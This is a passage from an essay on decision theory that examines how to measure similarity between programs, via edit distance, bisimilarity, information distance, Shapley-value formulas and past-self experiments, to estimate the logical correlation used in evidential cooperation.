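The mixture model needs a number for how far two agents overlap. In similarity-based games, a function gives the players such a number, but distant agents have to estimate it themselves. A general definition of how similar two programs are would make this easier. Computer scientists have many ways to compare programs, mostly for purposes such as checking software or sorting data into groups. In *Logical Correlation*, niplav (2025) found no established method for use in decisions and proposed two formulas.

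To be useful in the donation game, a measure should meet four conditions:

- It comes in degrees, because a distant agent is unlikely to be an exact copy.
- It stays the same when someone rewrites a program without changing how it decides, for example by renaming a variable.
- It changes when a small alteration reverses the program's output.
- It yields a value of *d*, or at least something one can convert into *d*.

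Five short programs can be used to test definitions of similarity. Suppose the letter in the donation game states the number of other players, *n*, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4. You are Doubler, a program that doubles *n* and cooperates if the result is above 5, which is when players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The other player runs one of the programs below, where C means "cooperate" and D means "defect".

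| Program | Code | Output for *n* = 1, 2, 3, 4 | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubler | `C if 2*n > 5 else D` | D, D, C, C | 1 |
| Renamed | `C if 2*players > 5 else D` | D, D, C, C | 1 |
| Lookup | `DDCC[n-1]` | D, D, C, C | 1 |
| Negator | `not(C if 2*n > 5 else D)` | C, C, D, D | −1 |
| CooperateBot | `C` | C, C, C, C | 0 |

Lookup picks the *n*th entry from a stored list. Negator runs Doubler and reverses the answer, so it defects whenever you cooperate. The values of *d* apply if you know the other program's code, you both receive the same letter, and, before opening it, you consider the four values of *n* equally likely.

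### Text and behaviour

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Starting from Doubler, it takes 5 edits to reach Negator, 7 to reach Renamed, and 18 to reach either Lookup or CooperateBot. Negator is therefore the nearest program, although it always does the opposite of Doubler. Lookup always gives the same answer as Doubler, but it is as far away as CooperateBot, which never reads the letter. Changing > to < in Doubler's code would reverse all its answers with a single edit, while adding a long comment could take thousands of edits without changing any answers.

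One can instead compare behaviour, and treat two programs as the same if they give the same output for every input. Doubler, Renamed and Lookup are then the same program, and the other two are different. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers this too coarse, because it equates a fast method of solving a problem with a search through every possible solution. This matters less to an evidential reasoner, because if she knows that a fast program and a slow one always agree, she can infer the output of either from the other.

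It can be much harder to find out whether two programs agree. With four possible inputs, you can run both programs on each. With unlimited inputs, there is no general method. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs give the same output as Doubler for every input and others don't, so the theorem applies to that property. Individual cases can still be easy, as with Renamed.

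Identical behaviour is also an all-or-nothing criterion. A graded measure could take the share of inputs on which the other program cooperates when you cooperate, and subtract the share on which it cooperates when you defect. This gives exactly the values of *d* in the table. The share of inputs on which the two programs agree is not a value of *d*, as was also true of the rate of agreement between two runs of a language model.

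However, these values describe someone who is uncertain only about the input, and they can depend on how likely each input is. For example, a program that cooperates only when *n* is 4 has a *d* of 0.5 with Doubler if the four values of *n* are equally likely, but 0.1 if 3 is nine times as common as 4. Once you have read that *n* is 3, there are no other inputs to average over. Any uncertainty you still have comes from not having finished the calculation, and a comparison across inputs doesn't show how to handle that kind of uncertainty.

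### Matching programs step by step

*Bisimilarity* compares programs by how they run. Two processes are bisimilar if each can match every move the other makes, and can keep doing so wherever those moves lead. niplav sets this idea aside because two programs are either bisimilar or not, with no degrees in between.

*A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (Różowski, Piedeleu and colleagues, 2026) studies a graded version for processes that can have several possible next moves. The distance between two processes is 0 if they are bisimilar. Otherwise it is 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the largest number of steps over which each can match every move the other can make.

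Suppose Doubler's moves are to read *n*, double it, compare the result with 5, and print the answer. Negator makes the same first three moves but reverses the answer before printing it, so its distance from Doubler is 2^(−3), or 1/8. Lookup differs from the second move on, so its distance is 1/2. CooperateBot differs from the start, so its distance is 1. If the calculation before the reversal were longer, Negator would be even closer to Doubler. Giving later differences less weight is wrong for comparing decisions, because the final step can reverse the answer.

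The result also depends on which moves one counts. If only the printed answer counts, Lookup is at distance 0 from Doubler, and Negator is at distance 1.

### Information distance

A more general candidate comes from information theory. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Information Distance* (2010) extends this to pairs of texts, defining the distance between *x* and *y* as the length of the shortest program that turns *x* into *y* and *y* into *x*.

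*Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of an image and its negative, which are very close because inverting every pixel converts either one into the other. Likewise, Negator is close to Doubler because a short program can add or remove the reversal.

Information distance is attractive because it is so general. Vitányi and colleagues explain that, up to a constant, it is the smallest of all distances that meet some reasonable conditions and that a computer can approximate, so two texts that are close by any such distance are also close by information distance. This generality is a disadvantage here, because the resemblance may have nothing to do with how the programs decide. For example, a decision program a million lines long is close to a version of CooperateBot that contains all million lines as an unused comment. But the program is far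 from a working copy of itself with a million lines of random characters in a comment, because any program that converts the original into the copy has to contain those characters.

Information distance has two further problems. Nobody can compute it in general, since one would have to show that no shorter program does the conversion, and some candidates may run forever, with no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Compression software gives a usable approximation. The distance also depends on the machine that runs the conversion program. For any two universal machines, the results differ by at most a constant, however long the texts are. This constant hardly matters for very long texts, but it can be larger than all the distances between five one-line programs, so two machines may rank those distances differently.

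Doubrovinski avoids the problem with comments by allowing only rewriting procedures that preserve the behaviour of any program given to them. Several procedures can be chained to turn one program into another. The distance between the two programs is the complexity of the most complex procedure in the chain, using the chain that makes this lowest. Renaming variables and editing comments take only simple procedures, so programs that differ only in these ways are close together.

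One might try to cheat by copying the second program into a comment in the first, one character at a time, and then making the comment the active code. A simple procedure can do the copying but not the final swap, because in other programs the comment might do something different from the active code. A procedure that made the swap only when the two agreed would be complex, because it would need information about which programs agree.

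Doubrovinski proves that these distances have no upper limit, whatever function the programs compute. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, he also proves that nobody could roughly estimate the distances, even with a device that could always determine whether a program would halt. The measure applies only to programs that compute the same function, so it gives no value for Negator or CooperateBot. When two programs do compute the same function, *d* is 1 for anyone who knows that they agree, however far apart they are. The distance is probably more relevant to how hard it is to discover that they agree.

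### Varying the inputs

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much you learn about one quantity by observing another. If all four values of *n* are equally likely, Doubler's output has one bit of mutual information with the outputs of Renamed, Lookup and Negator, and none with CooperateBot's. Zero is a sensible value for CooperateBot, whose output matches Doubler's half the time but provides no information about it. However, mutual information doesn't distinguish matching outputs from opposite ones, so Negator gets the same value as an exact copy, even though Doubler should cooperate with the copy and not with Negator.

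niplav considers a broader version that uses the whole course of each computation. One would start both programs from many different initial states and measure the mutual information between their histories. niplav likes the simplicity of this idea and would not be surprised if it turned out to be the correct definition, but notes that it takes a large number of runs. It also requires programs with inputs one can vary, whereas niplav wants to compare two fixed programs. Another difficulty is that if both histories include the same starting state, each reveals the input. In the test, CooperateBot's history would then share two bits with Doubler's, as many as a copy's would.

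One could also translate each program into a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects, and compare the diagrams. In Doubler's graph, arrows lead from *n* to 2*n*, then to the comparison with 5, and then to the output. In CooperateBot's graph, nothing leads to the output, so the two are clearly different. But if the graphs show only arrows, Doubler has the same graph as the version with < in place of >, which does the opposite. The graphs would also have to record how each quantity affects the next.

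A theory that relies on such graphs also needs a way to construct them. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this the biggest open problem for FDT, because there is no method for detecting from raw data which things depend on an agent's decision procedure.

### A formula for logical correlation

niplav takes the term *logical correlation* from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who suggested that an exact copy is fully under one's "logical control" and asked how this control should decline for agents who are merely similar. A twin whose fingernail is slightly longer than yours is still almost a copy. niplav contrasts her with an opponent who gives the same answers as you for completely different reasons, so that a slight change in the input would make the answers diverge. The aim is a formula that places the twin closer than this opponent.

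The formula compares two programs for a *Turing machine*, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Program 1 stops after *l*₁ steps with the output *o*₁, and *t*₁[*j*] is what its tape contains after *j* steps. The same symbols with a 2 describe the other program. The distance δ between two strings could be the number of positions at which they differ, and γ is a discount factor. The score is

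δ(*o*₁, *o*₂) + 1 − exp(−*S*)

where *S* is the sum of γ^*k* × δ(*t*₁[*l*₁ − *k*], *t*₂[*l*₂ − *k*]) for *k* from 1 up to the number of steps in the shorter run.

The first part of the score is the number of differences between the outputs. The second part compares the tapes one step before the end, two steps before the end and so on, giving less weight to earlier steps. A lower score means a higher logical correlation, and a program compared with itself scores 0. Because the second part, 1 − exp(−*S*), is always less than 1, a program with the same output as yours always scores lower than one whose output differs in even one place, however closely the second program's steps follow yours.

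To see how this works, let *n* be 3 and let each program use a tape of three binary digits. As a simplification, the machine can rewrite the whole tape in one step. The tape starts as 011, which is 3 in binary. It ends as 001 for "cooperate" or 000 for "defect". With γ at 1/2, the scores relative to Doubler are these:

| Program | Successive tapes | Difference in output | *S* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
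| Doubler | 011, 110, 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renamed | 011, 110, 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup | 011, 000, 001 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| CooperateBot | 011, 001 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Negator | 011, 110, 001, 000 | 1 | 2 | 1.86 |

For Lookup, the tapes one step before the end are 000 and 110. They differ in two places, which adds 2 × 1/2 = 1 to *S*. Both programs start from 011, so the earlier comparison adds nothing. The score is therefore 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63.

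The formula handles renaming well, but CooperateBot gets the same score as a program that always agrees with Doubler. If *n* were 1, CooperateBot's score would be 1.63, because Doubler would then defect. The score therefore describes only a single run, not what either program would do in other circumstances.

Timing also affects the score. Negator's extra step misaligns its tapes with Doubler's, because the formula counts backwards from the end. If Negator reversed the answer as part of its last calculation, its earlier tapes would match Doubler's exactly and its score would be 1. niplav suggests adding a penalty for runs of different length, which would separate CooperateBot from Lookup but move Negator further from Doubler.

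niplav has doubts about giving outputs priority. Consider one program that reaches your output in a completely different way, and another that runs your program and then flips every digit of the result. You seem to have far more control over the program that flips your output, yet the formula ranks it as less similar. niplav accepts this for the time being, while wishing for a better way to balance the two kinds of similarity.

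For an evidential reasoner, the comparison depends on what she knows. If she knows that the other program always gives the same output as she does, *d* is 1, and if she knows that it always gives the opposite output, *d* is −1. Both links are as strong as possible, but only the first is a reason to cooperate. If she has seen the other program agree with her only a few times, how it works becomes important, because steps that the two share are a reason to expect agreement in new cases.

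A reader of the post objected that correlations can be positive, negative or zero, whereas a distance only runs from near to far. On a scale of correlation, CooperateBot belongs halfway between a copy and Negator. A distance has no such midpoint, so it can't show where unrelated programs end and opposed ones begin. The obvious conversion, exp(−score), gives an estimated *d* of 0.15 for Negator, when the true *d* is −1. If all 19 opponents in the standard donation game were Negators, that estimate would be just high enough to recommend cooperation.

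### Tracking which parts of a computation matter

niplav gives three reasons for calling this first formula naive. If one program is the mirror image of another, moving left on the tape wherever the other moves right, the two are intuitively almost the same, but their tapes look very different. The formula compares the states of the tapes without asking which states influence the output. It also ignores the code, and one has to run both programs to use it.

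The second formula replaces the contents of the tape with a measure of influence, the *Shapley value*. This comes from game theory, where it divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. A participant's Shapley value is the difference she makes to the result when she joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time.

Here the participants are the cells of the tape, and a cell "joins" by flipping its digit before the program continues. Suppose two cells contain 0, and the program will next print 1 if both contain 1 and 0 otherwise. A cell's flip changes the output only if the other cell has already flipped. This happens in half of the possible orders, so each cell has a Shapley value of 1/2.

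To compare two programs, niplav picks one digit from each output and lists the Shapley values of all the cells at each step. Niplav then works back from the end, measuring the difference between the two programs' lists at each step and adding up the differences. The score is again 1 minus the exponential of minus this sum, plus 1 if the chosen output digits differ, so it lies between 0 and 2. Before comparing the lists, one may rearrange the cells of one tape to make the match as close as possible, as long as the same rearrangement applies at every step, which lets mirror-image programs match perfectly.

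This version identifies CooperateBot much better. Nothing on the tape affects its output, so all its Shapley values are 0, while not all of Doubler's are. Negator's values have the opposite sign to Doubler's, because whatever makes Doubler more likely to cooperate makes Negator more likely to defect. The signs could therefore indicate a negative dependence, but the formula uses them only to increase the distance.

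Even so, programs that decide differently can have the same Shapley values. Suppose one program prints 1 if both cells contain 1, and another prints 1 if either does. When both cells contain 0, a flip affects the second program only if it comes first, so each cell again has a value of 1/2. Both programs print 0 from this state. If they do so in a single step, their score is 0, a perfect match, although their outputs differ on two of the four possible inputs. The method also requires a lot of computation, since a tape of 20 cells has more than a million combinations of flips to test at each step.

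niplav points out other failures. Free rearrangement is too permissive, because it can make two quite different programs match. A penalty for complicated rearrangements would fall heavily on mirror-image programs, which are the reason for allowing rearrangement at all. The order of the work causes a similar problem. If one program calculates the left half of its output first and another starts with the right half, they score as very different even if they calculate each half in nearly the same way. niplav has no fix for this that isn't an "ugly hack".

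A commenter on the post questions the whole approach, arguing that programs almost never control one another. Instead, the commenter says, they coordinate when each follows the decision of a third program that both contain, called a contract. On this view, whether two agents share the part that settles the decision matters more than how similar they are overall. Near-copies that differ in that part might therefore be less strongly dependent than two agents that have only that part in common.

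### A psychological twin and CooperateBot

When Treutlein asked for input on ECL in 2018, one reader wrote that he would be much more confident in such cooperation if there were a sensible measure of similarity other than correlation. If you always cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, your choices match CooperateBot's perfectly. Yet it seems rational to defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with a psychological twin, because only the twin decides the way you do.

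The definition of *d* makes this distinction, since *d* is 0 for CooperateBot and 1 for a twin who would defect if you did. But you can't tell the two apart from records of past games, because you have never defected. You have to know what the other player would do if you did, which is why the reader wanted to compare the algorithms themselves.

Someone pointed out that programs with different code can cooperate by proving things about each other. The reader replied that he instead wanted a smooth measure of similarity, so that if two algorithms differed only in some extremely unlikely case, this would hardly reduce cooperation between them. He thought nobody knew how to define such a measure.

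A reply in the thread described a hypothetical oracle that takes two algorithms and their situations and reports which combinations of outputs are possible. If the algorithms and situations are fully specified, the oracle's answer has no degrees, since the two are either logically identical or not. On this view, similarity comes in degrees because we are uncertain about the other agent's algorithm, its situation, and perhaps what the oracle would report.

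For example, suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that the other player runs Doubler or an equivalent program, a 10 percent chance that it runs Negator and a 40 percent chance that it runs CooperateBot. If your choice doesn't affect these probabilities, *d* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4. A rare difference between two programs then has a small effect on *d*, as the reader wanted, because you are unlikely to be in the situation where it matters.

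This is a more promising source of values for *d* than any of the distances, and unlike them it can produce negative values. But it relies on an oracle, and nobody has described how the oracle works. The test programs don't need one because they are so simple that anybody can see which combinations of outputs are possible. For two agents who reason in different but related ways, the oracle would have to determine what one would do if the other's reasoning reached a different conclusion, which is the question a measure of similarity was meant to answer. According to the reply, it is unclear what the oracle would do in general, and it might conceivably find that humans are correlated with nothing at all.

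### At what level are two programs the same?

All these comparisons require describing each program at some level of detail. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6, the remainder is 3, and since 3 divides 6 exactly, the answer is 3. The other version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, going from 21 to 15, 9 and 3 and then from 6 to 3. Most mathematicians would call both Euclid's algorithm, but the subtraction version takes more steps and works for a child who can't yet divide. On a simple machine that represents numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can turn into the same program.

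Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". What counts as the same depends on the purpose. For someone working with limited computer memory, a difference in storage may be essential, while for a mathematician only the underlying idea may matter. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, likewise says that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision.

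Small differences can also add up. Blass and colleagues describe a program that follows a path through a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions, asking only the six on its path. Another program asks all 63 first and then works out the path. Between them is a series of programs: one asks the first question in advance, the next asks the first two, and so on. Each differs from the next only by trivial bookkeeping, yet the first and last look like different algorithms. A graded measure can handle such a series by adding up the small distances. Doubrovinski's measure is graded, but it counts only the most complex step in a chain, so two programs linked by a long series of simple rewrites still count as close.

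For evidential cooperation, differences between two programs matter only if they affect whether the agents make the same choice. A difference in memory use is irrelevant if it never affects the decision. But we have to know which differences affect the decision before we can choose the right level of detail for a similarity measure, so we can't use the measure to find out.

Similarity is hardest to define for humans. One could describe a person's "code" as the wiring of her neurons, as a set of habits and emotions, or as the argument she finds convincing. A participant in an online discussion imagines a machine that copies you but deletes a random 0.001 percent of the neurons, and asks how anyone could calculate, even in principle, the probability that the copy cooperates given that you do. The copy lacks hundreds of thousands of your neurons, but there may be no difference in the arguments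 you both find convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a more extreme case, in which two species independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. Members of the two species might have no similar cells and still make the same decision for the same reason.

The level at which programs are compared also determines how quickly dependence should fall as agents become less alike. A participant in another discussion guessed that, for programs that were neither designed nor selected by any process, logical correlation might fall exponentially with the number of bits that differ. If each differing bit removed 1 percent of the remaining dependence, two programs that differed in 202 bits would fall below the donation game's threshold. The reply was that programs should be compared at a more abstract level than bits, and that programs shaped by evolution or design tolerate small changes. A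 random change to an arbitrary program is likely to break it, but changing one letter in a gene usually has a limited, local effect, and cells contain proteins that cushion the effects of many mutations. This makes a slow decline plausible for living things, but it doesn't provide a rate.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a correct level. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm, which would leave FDT without a clear meaning. One response is that nearly all existing accounts of computation do imply that a single physical process runs very many algorithms at once, but that this is a defect a successful account would remove. The objection is less damaging to EDT, which doesn't need to identify a single correct algorithm for each agent. An evidential reasoner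 can use any description that helps her predict the other agent, though she still has to decide how much to trust it.

### Comparing a person with her past self

Since nobody can read a person's code, some people interested in ECL have compared choices instead. The closest available near-copy of you is yourself at another time. Tobias Baumann took positions from online chess games he had played in the previous month, leaving out those where the best move was obvious, and chose a move again. He expected to pick the same move about 80 percent of the time but did so in only 10 of 25 positions.

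In 2020, another writer ran a larger test with the board game Othello, using 20 games he had played against a computer in 2015. For each position, he hid the moves that followed, chose a move, and noted which others seemed about as good. In 144 positions, he chose his 2015 move 57 percent of the time, and that move was among those he found plausible 76 percent of the time. Because a match means less when few moves are legal, he also calculated a score from −1 to 1 that gives more credit for matches among many options. The score was 0.41 for his chosen moves and 0.52 for the plausible ones.

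Baumann suggested that such a figure could serve as a rough upper limit on how similar two different people are. The limit applies only to choices of this kind. Many moves in Othello are nearly equal in value, so a small change in mood or attention can lead a player to pick a different one. Neither man was playing a live game when he chose again, and Baumann thinks such differences in context most likely explain his result. A choice between cooperating and defecting might be more stable if someone reaches it after long thought.

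These percentages are also rates of agreement, not values of *d*. Two strong players who have never met will often choose the same move because it is the best one. Estimating *d* would require predicting the 2015 move from the position alone, then checking whether also knowing the 2020 move improves the prediction.

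## Whether the dependence is a fact about the agents or a belief about them

Alice and Bob are deterministic programs about to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each has a copy of the other's code. The programs are about equally complex, so neither has time to run the other to see what it does. Alice notices that the two have a similar overall structure and came from the same training process. She concludes that they will probably make the same choice, so her *d* with Bob is high.

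Her *d* might be a fact about the two programs, as the distance between two towns is a fact about the towns, or it might only describe what she believes. With fixed code and fixed inputs, exactly one of the four combinations of choices will occur, and the other three are mathematically impossible. Before the game, three reasoners might assign these probabilities:

| | Both cooperate | Only Alice cooperates | Only Bob cooperates | Both defect | *d* |
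|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Erin, who thinks the similarities are superficial | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Omar, who has run both programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Undefined |

Alice and Erin agree that each program has an even chance of cooperating, and disagree only about whether the two choices are correlated. Omar knows that both programs defect, so for him the probability conditional on Alice's cooperating is undefined. Nothing in the code corresponds to the number 0.6, which depends on what Alice has noticed and what she hasn't worked out.

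Many evidential reasoners accept this much. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes Ahmed's distinction between relative frequencies and conditional *credences*, which are a person's degrees of belief in one thing given another. On his view, EDT's recommendations depend on the credences. But one can agree with Ahmed and still think that some credences are correct and others mistaken. According to the subjectivity argument, there may never be a way to tell which credences about dependence between programs are correct.

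### Forecasts that nobody can check

Alice's *d* is the difference between two forecasts, one of what Bob does if she cooperates and one of what he does if she defects. She will perform only one of these acts, so if she cooperates and later learns what Bob did, she can test only the first forecast.

Sometimes we can say what would count as an answer to the untested question. If a quantum coin lands heads, a physicist can in principle calculate what would have followed from tails. But if Alice's program cooperates, it is mathematically impossible for it to defect, and FDT has to suppose impossibilities of this kind. Nobody can calculate what would follow from the program defecting without first deciding how much of the rest of mathematics to keep fixed. An evidential reasoner needs only probabilities, but she still gets them from rules of thumb that worked on other problems.

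Such rules can have a perfect record and still mislead. Suppose a player faces the donation game many times, against programs that can read her code. She believes that 30 percent of them will cooperate whatever she does, so she always defects, and 30 percent do cooperate. Suppose also that 90 percent would have cooperated with a version of her that cooperated. She earns $16.40 per round when she could have earned $34.20, and she never sees anything that contradicts her beliefs. The same thing can happen to a *logical inductor*, a formal model of a reasoner who learns mathematics by letting many simple forecasters bet against one another. With certain starting beliefs, logical inductors can keep defecting forever, even as their beliefs about mathematics become arbitrarily accurate.

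The player could try to remedy this by cooperating at random now and then to see what happens. Doing so gives up some payoff, and a random defection can also break up cooperation that was working. The remedy fails for distant agents because they never see each other's choices. Even if they could, a random choice would be poor evidence of what the other agent does when the player chooses by reasoning, as with Morgan's coin toss.

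The argument is that two reasoners could agree on every question that has a checkable answer and still disagree about *d*. This goes beyond the truism that every probability depends on a person's past observations. Such a disagreement can prevent cooperation that both would have welcomed. Alice might consider binding herself to cooperate with a certain kind of program, predict that Bob would respond badly, and drop the idea. Bob, using different rules of thumb, might predict that he would have responded well. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested, and both agents can repeat the mistake with others.

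Even agents who can talk to each other may not benefit from doing so. If Alice tells Bob "If you say coconut, I will cooperate", he learns that her program produces this sentence, but he still has to judge what the program would do if he said "coconut".

The problem is less serious if capable reasoners end up with the same rules of thumb. They will probably share some beliefs, such as that one's near-copy will do what one does, because those beliefs are so useful elsewhere. Beliefs about less obvious links between agents have less support, because the number of possible interactions between complex programs may grow much faster than the number of observations. One advocate of the argument is mildly optimistic and puts the chance that distant superintelligences fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20 percent. That figure is a guess about very capable agents, and people have far less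 experience to draw on than such agents do.

### Settling a disagreement about *d*

Suppose two people have to decide jointly whether to cooperate in the donation game. One thinks that each of the other players cooperates with probability 0.9 if the pair cooperates and 0.3 if the pair defects, so *d* is 0.6. The other thinks *d* is 0.04. If they average these figures, they get 0.32 and cooperate.

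It would be better to examine how each person reached their number. They could test both sets of rules on mathematical questions whose answers they can check, and give more weight to the rules that do better. If the second person's rules get nine times the weight, the combined *d* is about 0.10 and they defect. They could also pool their rules from the start and weigh them against each other using everything that either person has observed. This takes much more work, but it can reveal when a rule has a good record only because its original competitors were bad.

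Both versions assume that success on checkable questions carries over to questions nobody can check. People assume something similar whenever they generalize, but here they will never find out whether the assumption was justified. The training also has to stop before the two people learn enough to work out what the other players will do, because then they would no longer have a *d* to agree on.

One commenter asked for a worked example in which two near-twins disagree about whether they are correlated. The reply was that the twins would be estimating different quantities, since each wants to know how their own choice bears on the other's. The method works best when two people estimate the same link to a third party.

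Another commenter denied that correlations are given in advance. On this view, Alice can create a link to a distant agent by adopting a contract, the third program that both follow. The link then depends on the contract's uncertainty about the two agents rather than on Alice's, so it need not end when she learns the other agent's choice. But she still has to judge which contracts a distant agent follows, and she can't check that either.

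### Reasons for preferring one prior

The best reply to the subjectivity argument is that the structure of two programs can rule out some opinions about them. If Alice knows that Bob is an exact copy with the same input, she must give both mixed outcomes a probability of zero, and Erin's four equal probabilities would be a mistake.

Partial overlap also imposes limits. Suppose that Alice and Bob both run the same long calculation, and that each cooperates only if it returns "yes" and a separate check of their own also succeeds. Each check succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the other check and of the calculation. Alice's *d* then depends on how likely she thinks a "yes" is:

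| Probability of "yes" | Bob cooperates if Alice does | Bob cooperates if Alice defects | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Anyone who accepts this description and isn't certain of the calculation's result must have a positive *d*. The shared code is therefore an objective reason to link the two choices, but it doesn't determine how strong the link is. If all 19 opponents in the donation game were related to Alice as Bob is, she should cooperate in the first two rows and defect in the third. With a thousand opponents, she should cooperate in all three, so objective grounds for a positive *d* are more likely to settle her choice when the threshold is very low.

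Some philosophers think evidence can determine the strength too. *Evidential probability* is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition, and *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) treats it as objective. If it exists, two people who have the same evidence about Bob but disagree about *d* can't both be right, even if no observation could show which of them is wrong. Sceptics since the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 have doubted that it exists. A more modest position is that evidence objectively favours one hypothesis over another but doesn't determine a precise degree of belief. The example above fits this position well.

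The three grounds for dependence support an objectivist view to different degrees. With a shared reference class, the prior can come from observed frequencies. Suppose records of many groups show that 80 percent of players cooperated in half of the groups and 20 percent in the other half. A player who joins one of these groups knowing nothing else about it has a *d* of 0.36, and anyone with the same records should agree. But nobody has records of distant civilizations, and the choice of class can change the result. *Reference Classes* gives an example in which an event is stronger or weaker evidence of psychic powers depending on whether it happens to a relative or a colleague, although nothing in the world seems to favour either group.

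With population size, the dependence rests on a self-locating prior, such as SSA or SIA, and an opinion about how the ratio of cooperators to defectors varies with size. How the ratio varies is an empirical question, at least in principle. The prior is harder to defend as objective, and if Adlam is right, nothing makes one such prior correct in the purest cases. Similar source code provides a logical relation, which gives the firmest support of the three grounds if one can prove it but leaves the most room for disagreement without a proof.

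### When one agent sees a dependence and the other does not

Two agents can also have different values of *d* with respect to each other. Let *a* be the probability that Alice cooperates, *b* the probability that Bob does, and *j* the probability that both do. Then

- Alice's *d* over Bob is (*j* − *ab*)/(*a*(1 − *a*))
- Bob's *d* over Alice is (*j* − *ab*)/(*b*(1 − *b*))

If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.1 and *j* is 0.07, Alice's *d* is 0.08 and Bob's is 0.22, which are on opposite sides of the donation game's threshold. But the numerators are the same, so if the two agents use the same probabilities and neither choice is certain, either both values of *d* are zero or neither is. For only one agent to see a dependence, the two must have different information or different priors.

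Finnveden describes how different information can produce this. Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on her right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person paid. One of them receives a made-up report to start the process. Each agent then has good evidence about the choice on her right and none about the choice on her left, so she sees her own choice as evidence mainly about the agent on her left.

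A simpler version makes the consequences easier to calculate. Each agent has two buttons, and each button costs $1 and sends $3 to one of the other two. Alice has a *d* of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has the same over Carol, and Carol over Alice. In the other direction, every *d* is 0. Alice's own choice is evidence only about Bob's, so she has to consider what Bob's corresponding act would be:

| Alice sends $3 to | Bob's corresponding act | Alice's expected gain |
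|---|---|---|
| Bob | Sends $3 to Carol | −$1.00 |
| Carol | Sends $3 to Alice | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |
| Both | Sends $3 to both | 0.5 × $3 − $2 = −$0.50 |

Alice should therefore help Carol, who believes she can influence Alice, even though Alice has no influence over Carol. Alice believes she can influence Bob, so she wants him to help her on the same principle, and she gets evidence that he does by acting on it herself. If all three do so, each pays $1 and receives $3. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reaches the same conclusion about whom to help. Finnveden thinks such cooperation requires either a closed circle or an infinite line of agents, since otherwise someone would have to give with no prospect of receiving.

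### Deals between agents who disagree

Agents don't have to agree about *d* to make a deal. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden considers a case in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount *x* to Alice. If each has a *d* of 0.5 over the other, a transfer of $2.33 gives both an expected gain of about $0.17.

Now suppose that Alice's *d* is 0.8 and Bob's is only 0.3. Alice gains if 0.8*x* is more than $1, so *x* must be above $1.25. Bob gains if 0.3 × $5 is more than *x*, so *x* must be below $1.50. A deal is still possible, but only within that narrow range. In general, if at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal exists when

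(Alice's *d* × Bob's *d*) × (Bob's gain ÷ Alice's cost) × (Alice's gain ÷ Bob's cost) > 1

Here the product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 5 × 1 = 1.2. One agent's confidence can thus make up for the other's doubt.

In a large universe, many agents share Alice's values, and her choice is also evidence about what they choose. If she cooperates, they probably also give something up to cooperate. In Finnveden's example, one group of agents values only paperclips and another values only staples. Each paperclip agent can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, while staple agents need the same resources for either. Each agent has a *d* of 0.1 over members of the other group and 0.2 over other members of its own. For a single pair, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, so no deal is possible. With many agents on both sides, one divides this by 0.2 × 0.2, because the losses from cooperating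 now depend on the influence within each group. This gives 1.5, so a deal is possible.

This partly answers the worry about subjectivity. If the paperclip agents halved all their estimates of *d*, the result would still be 1.5, because it depends only on the ratio of their influence on the other group to their influence on their own. Two groups can therefore still cooperate even if one group's rules of thumb generally give higher values than the other's.

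Group size also cancels out, because the larger group can accept worse terms, but only if both sides agree on the sizes. Finnveden notes that each agent might take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. If each side thinks it outnumbers the other by two to one, the result falls from 1.5 to about 0.38, and the deal fails.

### Evidence that removes dependence and evidence that reveals it

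Some information removes dependence whatever its content, as the postal worker's forecast did in the donation game. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the possibility that distant superintelligences already know how we act, in which case our choices would be fixed from their point of view and they could not influence them.

Other information only reveals how strong the dependence was. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to use her algorithm or an unrelated one, so that her *d* is 0.5. Finding out will move it to 1 or 0, but the average of the two possible results is still 0.5. Finnveden proves that this holds for any observation that is equally likely whichever act the agent chooses:

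*d* = P(*e* true) × *d*(given *e* true) + P(*e* false) × *d*(given *e* false)

The choices of other members of one's reference class don't meet this condition, because one's own act is evidence about them. Observing those choices can therefore lower *d*, whatever they are.

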